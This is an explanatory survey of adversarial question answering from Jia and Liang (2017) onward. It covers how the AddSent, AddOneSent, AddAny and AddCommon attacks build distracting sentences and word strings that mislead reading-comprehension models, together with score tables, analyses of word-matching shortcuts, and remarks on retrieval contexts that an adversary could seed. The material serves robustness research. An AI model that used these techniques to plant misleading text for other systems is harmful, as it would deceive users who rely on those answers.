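# Adversarial question answering with false or conflicting contexts, from Jia and Liang (2017) onward

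## What is an adversarial context in question answering?

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. In the most studied form of the task, the system also receives a text in which to look up the answer. This text is its *context*, and it may be a paragraph, a hint, or a set of documents found by a search. An *adversarial context* is one that someone has written or altered to point to a wrong answer. This line of work began when Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one sentence to each paragraph in a set and found that the then-leading systems failed on questions they had previously answered correctly. Researchers first built such contexts to test whether high-scoring systems work out what a sentence means or merely match its words against the question. Later they also had a practical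 reason, because people had begun to rely on systems that answer from search results.

### Reading comprehension and its scores

Much of the early work used the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which contains 107,785 questions and their answers, based on paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers hired online spent about four minutes per paragraph writing up to five questions, and highlighted the answer to each one in the text. The interface reminded workers to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting, so that the questions would not simply repeat the paragraph.

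The answer to a SQuAD question is always a *span*, an unbroken stretch of the paragraph. For example, one paragraph says that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to the question of what causes precipitation to fall is "gravity". A system built for SQuAD chooses where in the paragraph the answer starts and ends instead of composing its own, so any sentence a tester adds to the paragraph also adds new spans it could choose.

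Rajpurkar and colleagues scored answers in two ways, both of which ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". *Exact match* is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, that is, an answer that a crowdworker gave. *F1* gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the system's words that occur in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that occur in the system's answer:

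F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "Elway" and the system answers "John Elway". One of the answer's two words is in the reference, so precision is 1/2. The reference's only word is in the answer, so recall is 1. F1 is then 2 × 1/2 × 1 / (1/2 + 1), or 0.67, while exact match is 0. If a question has several references, the highest score counts. The F1 for a whole test is the average over its questions, usually on a scale of 0 to 100.

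People do not score 100 either. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowdworker's answers against the others', they got 77.0 for exact match and 86.8 for F1, mostly because workers disagreed about how much to highlight ("monsoon trough" or "movement of the monsoon trough"). Their best model, a fairly simple statistical one, reached an F1 of 51.0. A year later, Jia and Liang reported an F1 of 84.7 for the best system and 91.2 for people, and they set out to test this near-parity.

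An average F1 score can understate the damage done by an adversarial context because F1 gives partial credit to wrong answers that share words with the right one. If the right answer is "University of Prague" and a misleading sentence leads the system to answer "University of Vienna", two of the three words match and the wrong answer scores 0.67, the same as "John Elway" did. Several later studies avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions and counting how often the system picks the particular wrong answer that the tester planted.

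### What a system can draw on besides the paragraph

The systems of 2017 and 2018 had little information to use except the paragraph. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) measured this with QANet, then among the strongest models on SQuAD. With the question and paragraph intact, QANet scored an F1 of 79.1. The score fell to 4.0 when Kaushik and Lipton replaced the paragraph with random words and scattered possible answers among them, and to 14.8 when they kept the real paragraph but assigned the question at random. QANet's correct answers therefore almost certainly came from relating the question to the text, however crudely.

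Language models learn from very large bodies of text, and much of what the text contains ends up in their parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Closed-book question answering* tests what a model has stored this way by giving it the question and no context. The term comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), which tested models of up to about 11 billion parameters. *Parametric knowledge* is what a model learned in training and can state without any context. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) contrasts it with contextual knowledge, the content of the passage that the model receives with the question.

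Models use both memory and the supplied paragraph to answer SQuAD questions. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) tested a family of small language models on these questions. The models' training text is entirely public, so they could check whether each answer had occurred there. On questions whose answers had occurred, the best model, with 2.2 billion parameters, got about 23% right from memory and 78% with the original paragraph. Models a quarter of that size got almost none right from memory and less than a tenth with the paragraph. Even when given a passage containing the answer, models did better if the answer had also appeared in their training text, so memory helps with reading too.

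The largest models have stored far more. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the article's text up to that fact. By that measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. But without intermediate reasoning, the same models could not reliably answer ordinary questions about 25 to 33% of the facts. Since SQuAD's paragraphs also come from Wikipedia, a current model has very probably stored much of what they contain.

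Language models can answer from memory, which complicates any test with an adversarial context. A right answer from QANet was evidence that it had found the right place in the text, but a language model may have ignored the text. Its memory can also be wrong. When asked without context which disease Nikola Tesla caught in 1873, one model answered malaria, but the answer in the SQuAD paragraph is cholera. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, found contradictions of this kind on 57 to 67% of SQuAD questions, depending on the model. They tested Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral, all much weaker than the models of 2026. A contradiction between context and parametric knowledge is called a *knowledge conflict*, and so is a contradiction between two parts of the context. To separate the effects of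 memory and context, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, first ask each question without any context and measure the harm only on questions that the model gets right. If the model then fails when a misleading statement is added, the failure can't be explained by its not knowing the answer.

### Contexts that come from a search

SQuAD guarantees that the paragraph contains the answer. Few real uses come with such a guarantee, and many systems now have to find their context themselves. In *retrieval-augmented generation* a language model answers after receiving documents that a search has found. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the method. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of up to a hundred words and turned each piece into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. A question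 becomes a vector too, and the retriever picks the few pieces whose vectors match it best. The generator, a language model, then reads the question together with each piece. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer is a weighted sum over the retrieved pieces:

P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(piece | question) × P(answer | question, piece)

A piece that matches the question more closely thus carries more weight in the answer. (A common arrangement today is simpler: the system pastes the documents into the model's prompt.)

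On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, Lewis and colleagues' system got 44.5% exactly right with a generator of only 400 million parameters, while closed-book models with 11 billion parameters got 34.5 to 36.6%. It also got 11.8% right on questions where no retrieved document contained the answer. A system that can only extract spans from the retrieved documents would have scored zero on those questions, so parametric knowledge must have contributed.

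A retriever selects text that matches the question, but text can match a question very well without answering it. For example, it may be a report on the same subject from another year or a page about a different person with the same name. A search can therefore produce much the same context as an adversary would, without anyone intending harm. Unlike SQuAD, retrieval also lets a real adversary add text to the model's context, by publishing a page that the search will find.

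### Distractors and lures

A *distractor* is a sentence or document in the context that resembles an answer to the question but does not correctly answer it, and the *lure* is the wrong answer it supports. A *gold context* states the correct answer. In Jia and Liang's best-known example, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The gold context is a paragraph about Super Bowl 50 that gives the answer, John Elway. The distractor is the added sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The system under test had answered correctly before this sentence was added, but afterwards it gave the lure, Jeff Dean.

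For such a test to be fair, Jia and Liang required that a person reading the altered paragraph still judge the original answer correct. The added sentence must therefore not contradict that answer, and they call such a sentence *compatible*. The Jeff Dean sentence is compatible because a different man's jersey number in a different game has no bearing on who was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII.

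Other researchers have dropped the condition. Longpre and colleagues took a passage on the American entry into the First World War and replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" throughout, so that the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917. The gold context is gone, and the passage contradicts the historical answer. Both alterations produce an adversarial context in the broad sense, but they test very different abilities.

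### Truth and scope

Two properties of a distractor account for much of the difference: whether it is true, and whether it is *in-scope*, meaning that it concerns the same entity, time and place as the question. A statement about a different entity, time or place is *out-of-scope*. The two properties are independent, so there are four combinations. As an example, the fictional town of Brackwell has one mayor at a time: Ada Pell in 2010, Ines Holm in 2015 and Tom Reyes in 2020. The question is who was mayor of Brackwell in 2010.

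| Kind of statement | Example | Relation to the correct answer, Ada Pell |
|---|---|---|
| True, in-scope | Ada Pell was mayor of Brackwell in 2010. | States it (gold context) |
| True, out-of-scope | Tom Reyes was mayor of Brackwell in 2020. | Compatible |
| False, in-scope | Tom Reyes was mayor of Brackwell in 2010. | Contradicts it |
| False, out-of-scope | Tom Reyes was mayor of Brackwell in 2015. | Compatible |

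Three of the four statements support the same lure, Tom Reyes, but only one of them contradicts the correct answer. A statement contradicts that answer only if it names someone else as Brackwell's mayor in 2010. Such a statement is in-scope, and it is false because the town had only one mayor that year. A statement about 2015 or 2020 is compatible with any answer for 2010, whether or not it is true.

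Wang and colleagues' notation makes the argument general. Let *s* be the scope of the question and *v*(*s*) the correct answer in that scope. A statement assigns a value *x* to a scope *t*. It is true if *x* = *v*(*t*) and in-scope if *t* = *s*. It contradicts the correct answer only if *t* = *s* and *x* ≠ *v*(*s*), which means it is both in-scope and false.

The argument holds only if the question has a single correct answer. If Brackwell had had two joint mayors in 2010, a statement naming the other one would be in-scope, different from "Ada Pell" and true. The scopes must also not overlap. A statement that somebody was mayor "from 2008 to 2020" also covers 2010, and Wang and colleagues excluded any supposedly out-of-scope statement whose time span included the date in the question.

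True, out-of-scope distractors are easy to find in ordinary reference works. Nebraska's minimum wage was $4.25 an hour at the start of 1997 and $5.15 a year later, so the second figure can serve as a distractor for a question about 1997. Ohio has an Adams Township in Clinton County, with 2,091 inhabitants at the 2010 census, and another in Coshocton County, with 790. Wang and colleagues use both pairs. In *TruthTrap*, Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues (2026) ask which country the Iranian writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife came from. She was Swiss, and the distractor accurately describes his marriage in 1931 to his second wife, a German student. The older examples fall elsewhere in the table. The Jeff Dean sentence is false and out-of-scope, since it concerns a game that never took place, and the declaration of war on Taiwan is false and in-scope.

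The meaning of an error depends on the kind of distractor used. When a gold context appears with a compatible distractor, the text settles the question. A reader who knows nothing about Brackwell can still find its mayor for 2010 by checking the dates, so a system that answers "Tom Reyes" has misread. When the gold context appears with a false, in-scope statement, careful reading shows only that the two cannot both be right. Choosing between them takes outside knowledge or some reason to trust one source over the other. When the false statement appears alone, a system that faithfully follows its context will give the lure. Its mistake is trusting the text, which many users expect it to do.

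## How did Jia and Liang build their distracting sentences, and what did they find?

The Jeff Dean sentence had to share enough words with the question to mislead a system that only matches words, while leaving John Elway as the correct answer. Jia and Liang needed such sentences for hundreds of questions, so they wrote a program to draft them and paid crowdworkers to repair and check the drafts. They also built a second kind of attack, which adds meaningless strings of words.

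### The formal set-up

Call the paragraph *p*, the question *q* and the correct answer *a*. A model *f* reads the first two and returns an answer *f*(*p*, *q*). Its ordinary score, or *standard accuracy*, is the mean F1 over the *N* questions in the test:

Acc(*f*) = (1/*N*) Σ F1(*f*(*p*, *q*), *a*)

An *adversary* is a function *A* that takes an example (*p*, *q*, *a*), and in some versions the model as well, and returns a new example (*p*′, *q*′, *a*′). *Adversarial accuracy* is the model's mean score on the new examples:

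Adv(*f*) = (1/*N*) Σ F1(*f*(*p*′, *q*′), *a*′), where (*p*′, *q*′, *a*′) = *A*(*p*, *q*, *a*, *f*)

Under these definitions alone, an adversary could bring any model's score close to zero by replacing every paragraph with unrelated text. Jia and Liang therefore require each new example to be valid, meaning that a person who reads *p*′ would judge *a*′ to be the correct answer to *q*′. They also require it to be close to the original, but they don't define closeness formally.

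The idea comes from image recognition. In a well-known example, which Jia and Liang showed in a talk about their work, a classifier labels a photograph "panda" with 58% confidence. After someone adds noise too faint for a person to see, the classifier labels it "gibbon" with 99% confidence. The classifier is reacting to a change that doesn't affect what the picture shows. The nearest equivalent for text would be a paraphrase, but replacing even one word can change a sentence's meaning, and programs that reword sentences often do so by accident.

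Jia and Liang's distracting sentences exploit *overstability*, their term for a model's failure to notice when a small change in wording changes what a sentence means. For example, "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" differ in two words and report different events, but an overstable model treats the second sentence as if it were the first.

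Jia and Liang's attacks add a sentence *s* to the paragraph *p* without changing its original text, the question *q* or the answer *a*, so (*p*, *q*, *a*) becomes (*p* + *s*, *q*, *a*). The new example is valid as long as *s* is compatible with the correct answer. They always put *s* at the end of the paragraph, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary. At the start, it would stand where readers expect the paragraph's topic, and in the middle, it could separate a word like "he" from the name it refers to.

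### AddSent, step by step

The main attack is *AddSent*. Jia and Liang explain it with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

Step 1 changes the question so that a statement answering the new question doesn't answer the original. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of relations between words. It replaces names and numbers with nearby words in GloVe, a published table that gives each word a vector of 100 numbers. The vectors are computed from how often words occur near each other in Wikipedia and other text, so words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. For example, "NBC" is close to "ABC". The program takes the nearest word with the same part of speech, or the nearest word of any kind if none of the first hundred qualifies. The question becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"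 If the program finds nothing to replace, it returns the original example without an added sentence.

Step 2 supplies a fake answer, the lure. Jia and Liang sorted answers into 26 types and chose one fake answer for each type by hand. Most of the types, such as "person", are categories that standard language-processing software assigns automatically. Jia and Liang added a few of their own, such as "abbreviation". "Jeff Dean" is the fake answer for every question whose correct answer is a person. In the ABC example, the software labels the correct answer as a proper noun but not as the name of a person, place or organisation, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".

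Step 3 combines the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 handwritten rules based on the question's grammatical structure. One rule turns questions of the form "what/which [noun phrase] [verb phrase]?" into "The [noun phrase] of [answer] [verb phrase]". The result here is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Nobody checks the statement against the facts, and it is nearly always false because the answer is a stock one. Jia and Liang only needed it not to contradict the correct answer to the original question.

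The Central Park sentence is absurd but grammatical. Other drafts are ungrammatical, such as "Tadakatsu moved the city of Chicago to in 1881," which the program produces from the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" In step 4, five crowdworkers therefore correct each draft independently. Their versions of this one include "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" and "Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881." Three more crowdworkers then remove any version that is ungrammatical or incompatible, which leaves between zero and five approved sentences per question.

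AddSent tries each approved sentence on the model under test and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If *S* is the set of approved sentences, the model's score on a question is

min over *s* in *S* of F1(*f*(*p* + *s*, *q*), *a*)

A model gets full credit only if it answers correctly with every version. The selection takes at most five runs of the model and no knowledge of its inner workings. The human labour was too expensive to repeat for all of SQuAD's training questions, so Jia and Liang used the uncorrected drafts from Step 3 when they tried retraining a model on distractors. The retraining had limited success.

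If no sentence passes the filter, the original example goes into the test unchanged. This happened fairly often, judging from *Adversarial Examples for SQuAD*, a public copy of the data on Hugging Face. Jia and Liang tested on 1,000 questions, and the copy has 1,787 entries for the version of the test with one added sentence per question. If 1,000 of those entries are the originals, 787 questions received a distractor and the other 213 counted towards the average unchanged. By the same reasoning, AddSent had 2,560 altered paragraphs, a little over three for each question that received a distractor.

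### A random sentence, and ten arbitrary words

*AddOneSent* uses the same approved sentences but picks one at random instead of searching for the one that hurts the model most. It never runs the model, so every model is tested on the same altered paragraphs, and a failure can't be due to a sentence tailored to that model.

*AddAny* instead adds a sequence of ten words, grammatical or not, tailored closely to the model. Even a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ such sequences, far too many to try, so Jia and Liang search for a harmful one a word at a time. They start with ten random words from the 1,000 most frequent in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English. The program then goes through the ten positions in random order, tries 20 random common words and every word of the question at each, and keeps the word that most harms the model's performance.

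To measure the harm, the program uses the probabilities that the model assigns to all possible answers, and computes the F1 score to expect from them:

expected F1 = Σ P(answer | *p* + *s*, *q*) × F1(answer, *a*)

The search uses expected F1 because it falls as soon as some probability shifts from the correct answer to a wrong one. Changing one word usually leaves the model's top answer the same, so if the search used that answer's F1, most steps would show no progress. The search stops when the top answer has no word in common with the correct one. If that hasn't happened after three passes over the ten positions, the program starts four more random strings and continues with all five for up to three more passes.

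In their talk, Jia and Liang showed one search on the Tesla question. It began with "heavy industry art countries applied design theory even medical process". The program replaced "theory" with "city", then "applied" with "what", and eventually reached "what 30 city 1880 what move city city medical move". Adding this string to the end of the paragraph changed the model's answer from "Prague" to "medical".

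This search requires many runs of the model. If a question has ten different words, each position has 30 candidates, so one pass over a single string takes 300 runs, and a search that uses all six passes takes 5,400. An outsider would also need access to the model's probabilities, which many systems do not provide.

Both AddSent and AddAny reuse words from the question, an obvious way to mislead a system that matches words. To test whether this was necessary, Jia and Liang built *AddCommon*, which runs the same search as AddAny but tries only common words. On the Tesla question, the search produced "finally back would move york hotel through then immediately later", and the model answered "york hotel". The added words don't have to contain the wrong answer. One question asked which act sets the terms for judging the sanity of members of the Scottish Parliament. The correct answer is the Mental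 Health (Care and Treatment) (Scotland) Act 2003. After the program added ten unrelated words, the model answered with the British Nationality Act 1981, which the original paragraph also mentions.

### The damage to sixteen models

Jia and Liang developed the attacks using two neural networks from 2016, BiDAF and Match-LSTM. They tested each as a single model and as an *ensemble*, several separately trained copies that pool their predictions. They then ran AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve other published systems that they had not used during development.

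Every attack sharply lowered the models' F1 scores. For the four development models, the average fell from 75.7 to 31.3 under AddSent, to 46.1 under AddCommon and to 6.7 under AddAny. Across all sixteen models, it fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent and to 46.6 under AddOneSent. The table gives scores for the four development models, some of the others, and people.

| | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent | AddCommon | AddAny |
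|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 39.0 | 27.3 | 38.9 | 7.6 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 41.8 | 29.4 | 51.0 | 11.7 |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 | 41.7 | 4.8 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 | 52.6 | 2.7 |
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 | – | – |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 | – | – |
| Dynamic Chunk Reader | 69.3 | 45.1 | 37.8 | – | – |
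| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 30.4 | 23.2 | – | – |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 | – | – |

The twelve systems that Jia and Liang had not used during development fell on average from about 75 to 38 under AddSent, a somewhat smaller drop than for the four they had used. The attack may be slightly overfitted to those four, but most of its effect carried over to the other systems. Each of the sixteen systems lost between 27 and 46 points. With 1,000 questions, chance moves an average by only a point or two, far too little to explain losses of this size.

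These averages probably understate the effect of a distractor, because they include questions that never received one. If 213 of the 1,000 questions stayed unaltered and the sixteen models scored their usual average of 75.4 on them, then their average under AddSent on the other 787 would be about 26 rather than 36.

A system's score on the original paragraphs was a poor guide to its score under AddSent. The ReasoNet ensemble had the best score on the original paragraphs, but a single Mnemonic Reader beat it by seven points under AddSent. The BiDAF ensemble scored almost eleven points higher than the Dynamic Chunk Reader on the original paragraphs but lower under AddSent. Combining several copies of BiDAF raised its score by 4.5 points on the original paragraphs but gave no gain under AddSent. Jia and Liang suggest, but did not test, that the two Mnemonic Readers did best because they have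 a component that relates distant parts of a paragraph, which may help them gather all the evidence for the correct answer.

### Could people still answer the questions?

The results show a weakness in the models only if people can still find the right answer. Jia and Liang showed each original and each altered paragraph to three crowdworkers, who copied their answers from the text. Jia and Liang then used the majority answer, or picked one at random if all three disagreed. People scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs and 79.5 on the ones altered by AddSent.

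Much of the 13-point drop in human performance comes from the way AddSent selects its sentences, rather than from the distractors confusing people. AddSent takes the worst result from up to five versions of a paragraph, so a single slip on any version counts as a failure. A deterministic model such as BiDAF always gives the same answer to the same paragraph and question, but people make occasional slips on any text. If a panel of three erred at random on 5% of questions and the added sentences had no effect, the chance of at least one error in five attempts would still be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. This bias always makes people look worse, though the real inflation was smaller than in this example because most questions had fewer than five versions and people tend to slip on the same hard questions.

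AddOneSent avoids the problem because each question has only one altered version, so there is no worst result to select. In this fairer comparison, people scored 89.2, which was 3.4 points below their original score, while the sixteen models lost 28.8 points on average. The human errors under AddSent fit the same explanation. When people answered a question correctly at first but incorrectly after the alteration, their wrong answer came from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time, whereas the models' wrong answers nearly always did.

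Jia and Liang also checked 100 randomly chosen distracting sentences from cases where AddSent had turned a correct answer by the BiDAF ensemble into a wrong one. In these cases, a faulty distractor could cause the model's answer to be wrongly counted as an error. One sentence contradicted the correct answer because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", and the crowdworkers had not caught it. The method carries this risk because words with similar vectors often name different things, like ABC and NBC, but are sometimes near-synonyms. Seven other sentences had small grammatical errors, such as "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters", but were easy to understand. Even if the true rate of contradictions were five in a hundred, it would explain very little of a 39-point loss.

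The evidence that AddAny is fair is weaker. Its search needs thousands of answers per question, so Jia and Liang could not run it on people. The program also does nothing to prevent contradictions. Jia and Liang checked 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures by hand and found no contradictions. They also argue that incoherent text can't be evidence for a wrong answer, which seems right. For example, one paragraph says that Huguenot colonists kept arriving until 1700 and that their numbers then declined. When the program added "expected yet later be basis need young only required 1961", the BiDAF ensemble gave 1961 as the year the decline began. No reader would take that string as a reason to change the answer. But hardly anyone would find such a string in a real document either, so AddAny's score of 6.7 shows how badly a model can fail when a program searches for words that mislead it, and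 AddSent's 36.4 is closer to how a model would score on misleading prose.

### Do distractors chosen for one model mislead another?

In image recognition, a picture altered to cause an error in one classifier often causes errors in others. Jia and Liang tested whether the same holds for text by taking the altered paragraphs that each attack had selected for one of the four development models and giving them to the other three.

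AddSent sentences that were especially harmful to one model tended to be especially harmful to the others. The four models averaged 31.3 on sentences selected for the model being tested, about 36 on sentences selected for one of the other models, and about 43 on the random sentences of AddOneSent. For instance, the BiDAF ensemble scored 46.9 with random sentences, 39.1 with sentences selected for the single Match-LSTM, which has a different design, and 34.2 with sentences selected for itself.

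AddAny's strings transferred between models less well than AddSent's sentences. The models averaged 6.7 on strings found by searching against them, but about 51 on strings found by searching against another model. The BiDAF ensemble's score fell from 80.0 to 2.7 on its own strings, but only to 60.9 on those found for the single Match-LSTM. Strings transferred better between closely related models. Those found for the BiDAF ensemble lowered the single BiDAF's score to 25.0. Roughly two-thirds of AddAny's effect therefore came from peculiarities of the particular model, which the search had found by trial and error, whereas AddSent mostly exploited a weakness that all these systems shared.

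### Scores of later models

All sixteen systems date from 2017 or earlier. Newer systems did better on the same altered paragraphs, though not as well as you would expect from their scores on the original ones. Jia's dissertation, *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems* (2020), adds results for five systems published after the original paper. The best was an ensemble based on BERT, an early language model that learns from large amounts of text before its training on SQuAD. It scored 91.5 on the original paragraphs, about a point below people. It scored 70.7 under AddOneSent and 61.1 under AddSent, in both cases more than 18 points below people.

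Researchers still use the attacks as a standard test of robustness, for example in *Look Within or Look Beyond?* (2025), which compares methods of adapting language models to a task. High scores call for some caution. Jia points out that developers who know how the distractors are made can reach a high score just by adding similar ones to the training data, and that the resulting model may still fail on slightly different distractors.

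## Why did models choose the inserted sentence?

An added sentence might make a model less certain in general, so that its wrong answers come from anywhere in the paragraph, or the model might mistake the new sentence for the one that answers the question. Jia and Liang looked at questions that their four development models had answered exactly right before AddSent and wrongly afterwards. In 96.6% of these failures, the wrong answer came from the added sentence, though it was only a small part of the text.

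Models chose the inserted sentence because of something in its wording, not its position. Jia and Liang normally put it at the end of the paragraph, so a model that favoured final sentences would have made the same errors. When they moved it to the start and used different fake answers, a BiDAF model scored 34.3, almost the same as the 34.8 it scored with the usual arrangement.

### Overstability and oversensitivity

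The classifier that mistook a panda for a gibbon was *oversensitive* because it treated two pictures of the same thing as different. An overstable reading model treats sentences about different events as the same, such as "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". The remedies are also opposite, since the classifier has to ignore more differences and the reading model has to ignore fewer.

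The same model can overlook a change in meaning and overreact to a change in wording. Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, trace both faults partly to the vectors a network uses to represent words. "America" and "Canada" have very similar vectors, so swapping them hardly changes how the network represents a sentence. "1790s" and "nineties of the 18th century" mean the same thing but have quite different representations, so a model may treat them as unrelated. Models showed this oversensitivity on *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese test set, where they changed their answers to 16 to 22% of questions after a paraphrase.

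AddSent picks new names and numbers that are close to the originals in GloVe vector space, and many question-answering models of the time represented words as vectors of this kind. The attack therefore changes the meaning of the sentence while changing the model's input very little. Jia and Liang examined 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures and found a changed name in 75, a changed number or date in 17 and an antonym in 33 (some sentences had more than one change).

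### Verbatim matches and short questions

Jia and Liang also compared the questions that a model still answered correctly under AddSent with those it then got wrong. They found two differences, and both suggest that the models were matching words.

The BiDAF ensemble was more likely to answer correctly despite the inserted sentence when the question repeated exact wording from the original paragraph. Of the questions it still got right, 41.5% shared a four-word sequence with that paragraph, compared with only 21.0% of those it now got wrong. A person who understands the paragraph can recognise the answer in either case. A model that looks for the best match does better when the original paragraph repeats the question word for word, because the inserted sentence, with its altered words, then competes with a closer match.

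The second factor is question length. Of the questions the ensemble still got right, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it got wrong. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question. Changing one of only two informative words removes half of the overlap, so the added sentence may no longer look relevant, whereas changing one of ten can leave nine in place. A reader who checks every condition in the question would reject the added sentence in both cases, because a single wrong name or date rules it out.

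Length doesn't explain the difference in repetition, because shorter questions have fewer chances of a match. An eight-word question contains only five four-word sequences, compared with twelve in a fifteen-word question. But Jia and Liang compared existing questions, and those that repeat the paragraph may also be easier in other ways.

### The right type of answer near the right words

Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, had already argued that many SQuAD questions could be answered with a simple rule, which is to choose a span of the type the question asks for, close to the question's important words. For example, one question asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The paragraph mentions building activity in palaces and churches, and later lists Krasinski Palace (1677-1683), Wilanow Palace (1677-1696)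 and St. Kazimierz Church (1688-1692). A full reading would connect the list with the earlier sentence, but applying the rule only requires finding the dates next to the church's name.

To test how far such a rule could go, Weissenborn and colleagues built a simple network called FastQA. A plain version, given no direct information about which words the question and paragraph shared, reached an F1 of 58.2. Adding one number for each word in the paragraph, 1 if the word also occurred in the question and 0 if it didn't, raised the score to 71.8. The finished FastQA scored 77.1 on SQuAD's test set, when the best single model on the public leaderboard had 77.9. It lacked the elaborate components that most of its rivals used to compare the question and the paragraph word by word.

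Weissenborn and colleagues then inspected FastQA's answers by hand. They attributed 35 of 55 errors directly to the rule, which also covered 44 of 50 correct answers. The errors are better evidence that FastQA followed the rule. A correct answer usually has the right type and appears near words from the question, so a careful reader's answers would mostly fit the rule too.

An AddSent distractor meets both conditions by design, since it puts a wrong answer of the right type among words from the question. In the best-known example, the question identifies a man by five words, "quarterback", "38", "Super", "Bowl" and "XXXIII". The sentence about John Elway contains all of them except "quarterback". The distractor, "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", has exact matches for only two, so a model that counted exact matches would still choose Elway. But if the model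 also counted "37", "Champ" and "XXXIV" as near-matches because their vectors are similar to those of the words they replaced, the distractor would match all five, and the model could choose Dean.

The usual checks for shortcuts could not have detected this shortcut. Kaushik and Lipton scrambled either the question or the passage and found that, on some datasets, models still answered many questions correctly. In the Children's Book Test, a model must supply the word missing from a sentence, given the 20 sentences before it. When the word was a verb, one model got 55.7% right without those 20 sentences and 52.5% with them. On Who-did-What, a set of questions about news articles, another model got 52.2% right without the real question and 67.0% with it.

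As the first section described, Kaushik and Lipton found that QANet's score on SQuAD collapsed without either the question or the passage, and they judged the dataset unusually well designed. Their result rules out a model that ignores the question, but not one that matches words between the question and the passage, since that model would also fail without either text.

### Which words of the question mattered

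If models match words, a distractor should work better when it keeps the words that a model relies on. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta et al., 2018) tested this on QANet using integrated gradients, a method that divides the credit for an answer among the words of the question.

The method compares the real question with an empty one and leaves the paragraph as it is. Let *F* be the probability that the model gives to its answer, *x* the numbers that represent the question, and *x*′ the numbers for the empty question. The credit for the component *x*ᵢ is

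(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the empty question to the real one. At each point the derivative measures how strongly the probability responds to that component, and the integral adds up these responses. All the components' credits sum to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), the total change in probability that the question causes.

Mudrakarta and colleagues tested QANet on 1,000 pairs of a question and an AddSent sentence, all with questions that it had answered correctly on the original paragraph. The added sentence misled QANet in 508 cases. When the sentence lacked a noun or adjective with high credit, 63% of the attacks failed, compared with 40% of the other attacks. With 1,000 cases, chance alone would hardly ever produce a gap of 23 points.

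They could also make some failed attacks succeed by restoring a question word that the inserted sentence lacked. For the question "Who was Count of Melfi", the sentence "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" did not mislead QANet, but "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Melfi" did. Neither sentence answers the question. In another case, the word "Super" had little measured influence on QANet's answer to a question about Super Bowl XXIV, and inserting a sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" changed that answer.

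The model therefore relied on some words of the question and gave little weight to others. This explanation is more specific than Jia and Liang's comparison because it partly predicts which distractors will work. However, two in five attacks failed even when the inserted sentence kept all the high-credit nouns and adjectives.

### SQuAD 2.0 and the guaranteed answer

Jia and Liang soon proposed a reason for all this, together with Rajpurkar, the lead author of the original SQuAD. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don’t Know*, pointed out that every SQuAD paragraph is certain to contain the answer. A model can therefore score each span for how well it matches the question and return the best one:

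answer = the span with the highest match(span, question)

A model that picks the best match does not need to check whether that match is good enough. It would choose the St. Kazimierz dates even if the paragraph gave them as the years of a fire, as long as nothing else matched better. AddSent defeats this method by adding a sentence that matches better.

SQuAD 2.0 addressed this problem by adding 53,775 questions that the paragraphs don't answer. Crowdworkers had to make each question relevant to its paragraph, so that a model couldn't reject it just because the two had few words in common. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible answer of the right type. Otherwise, a model could reject a question that asked for a company, for example, just because the paragraph didn't mention one.

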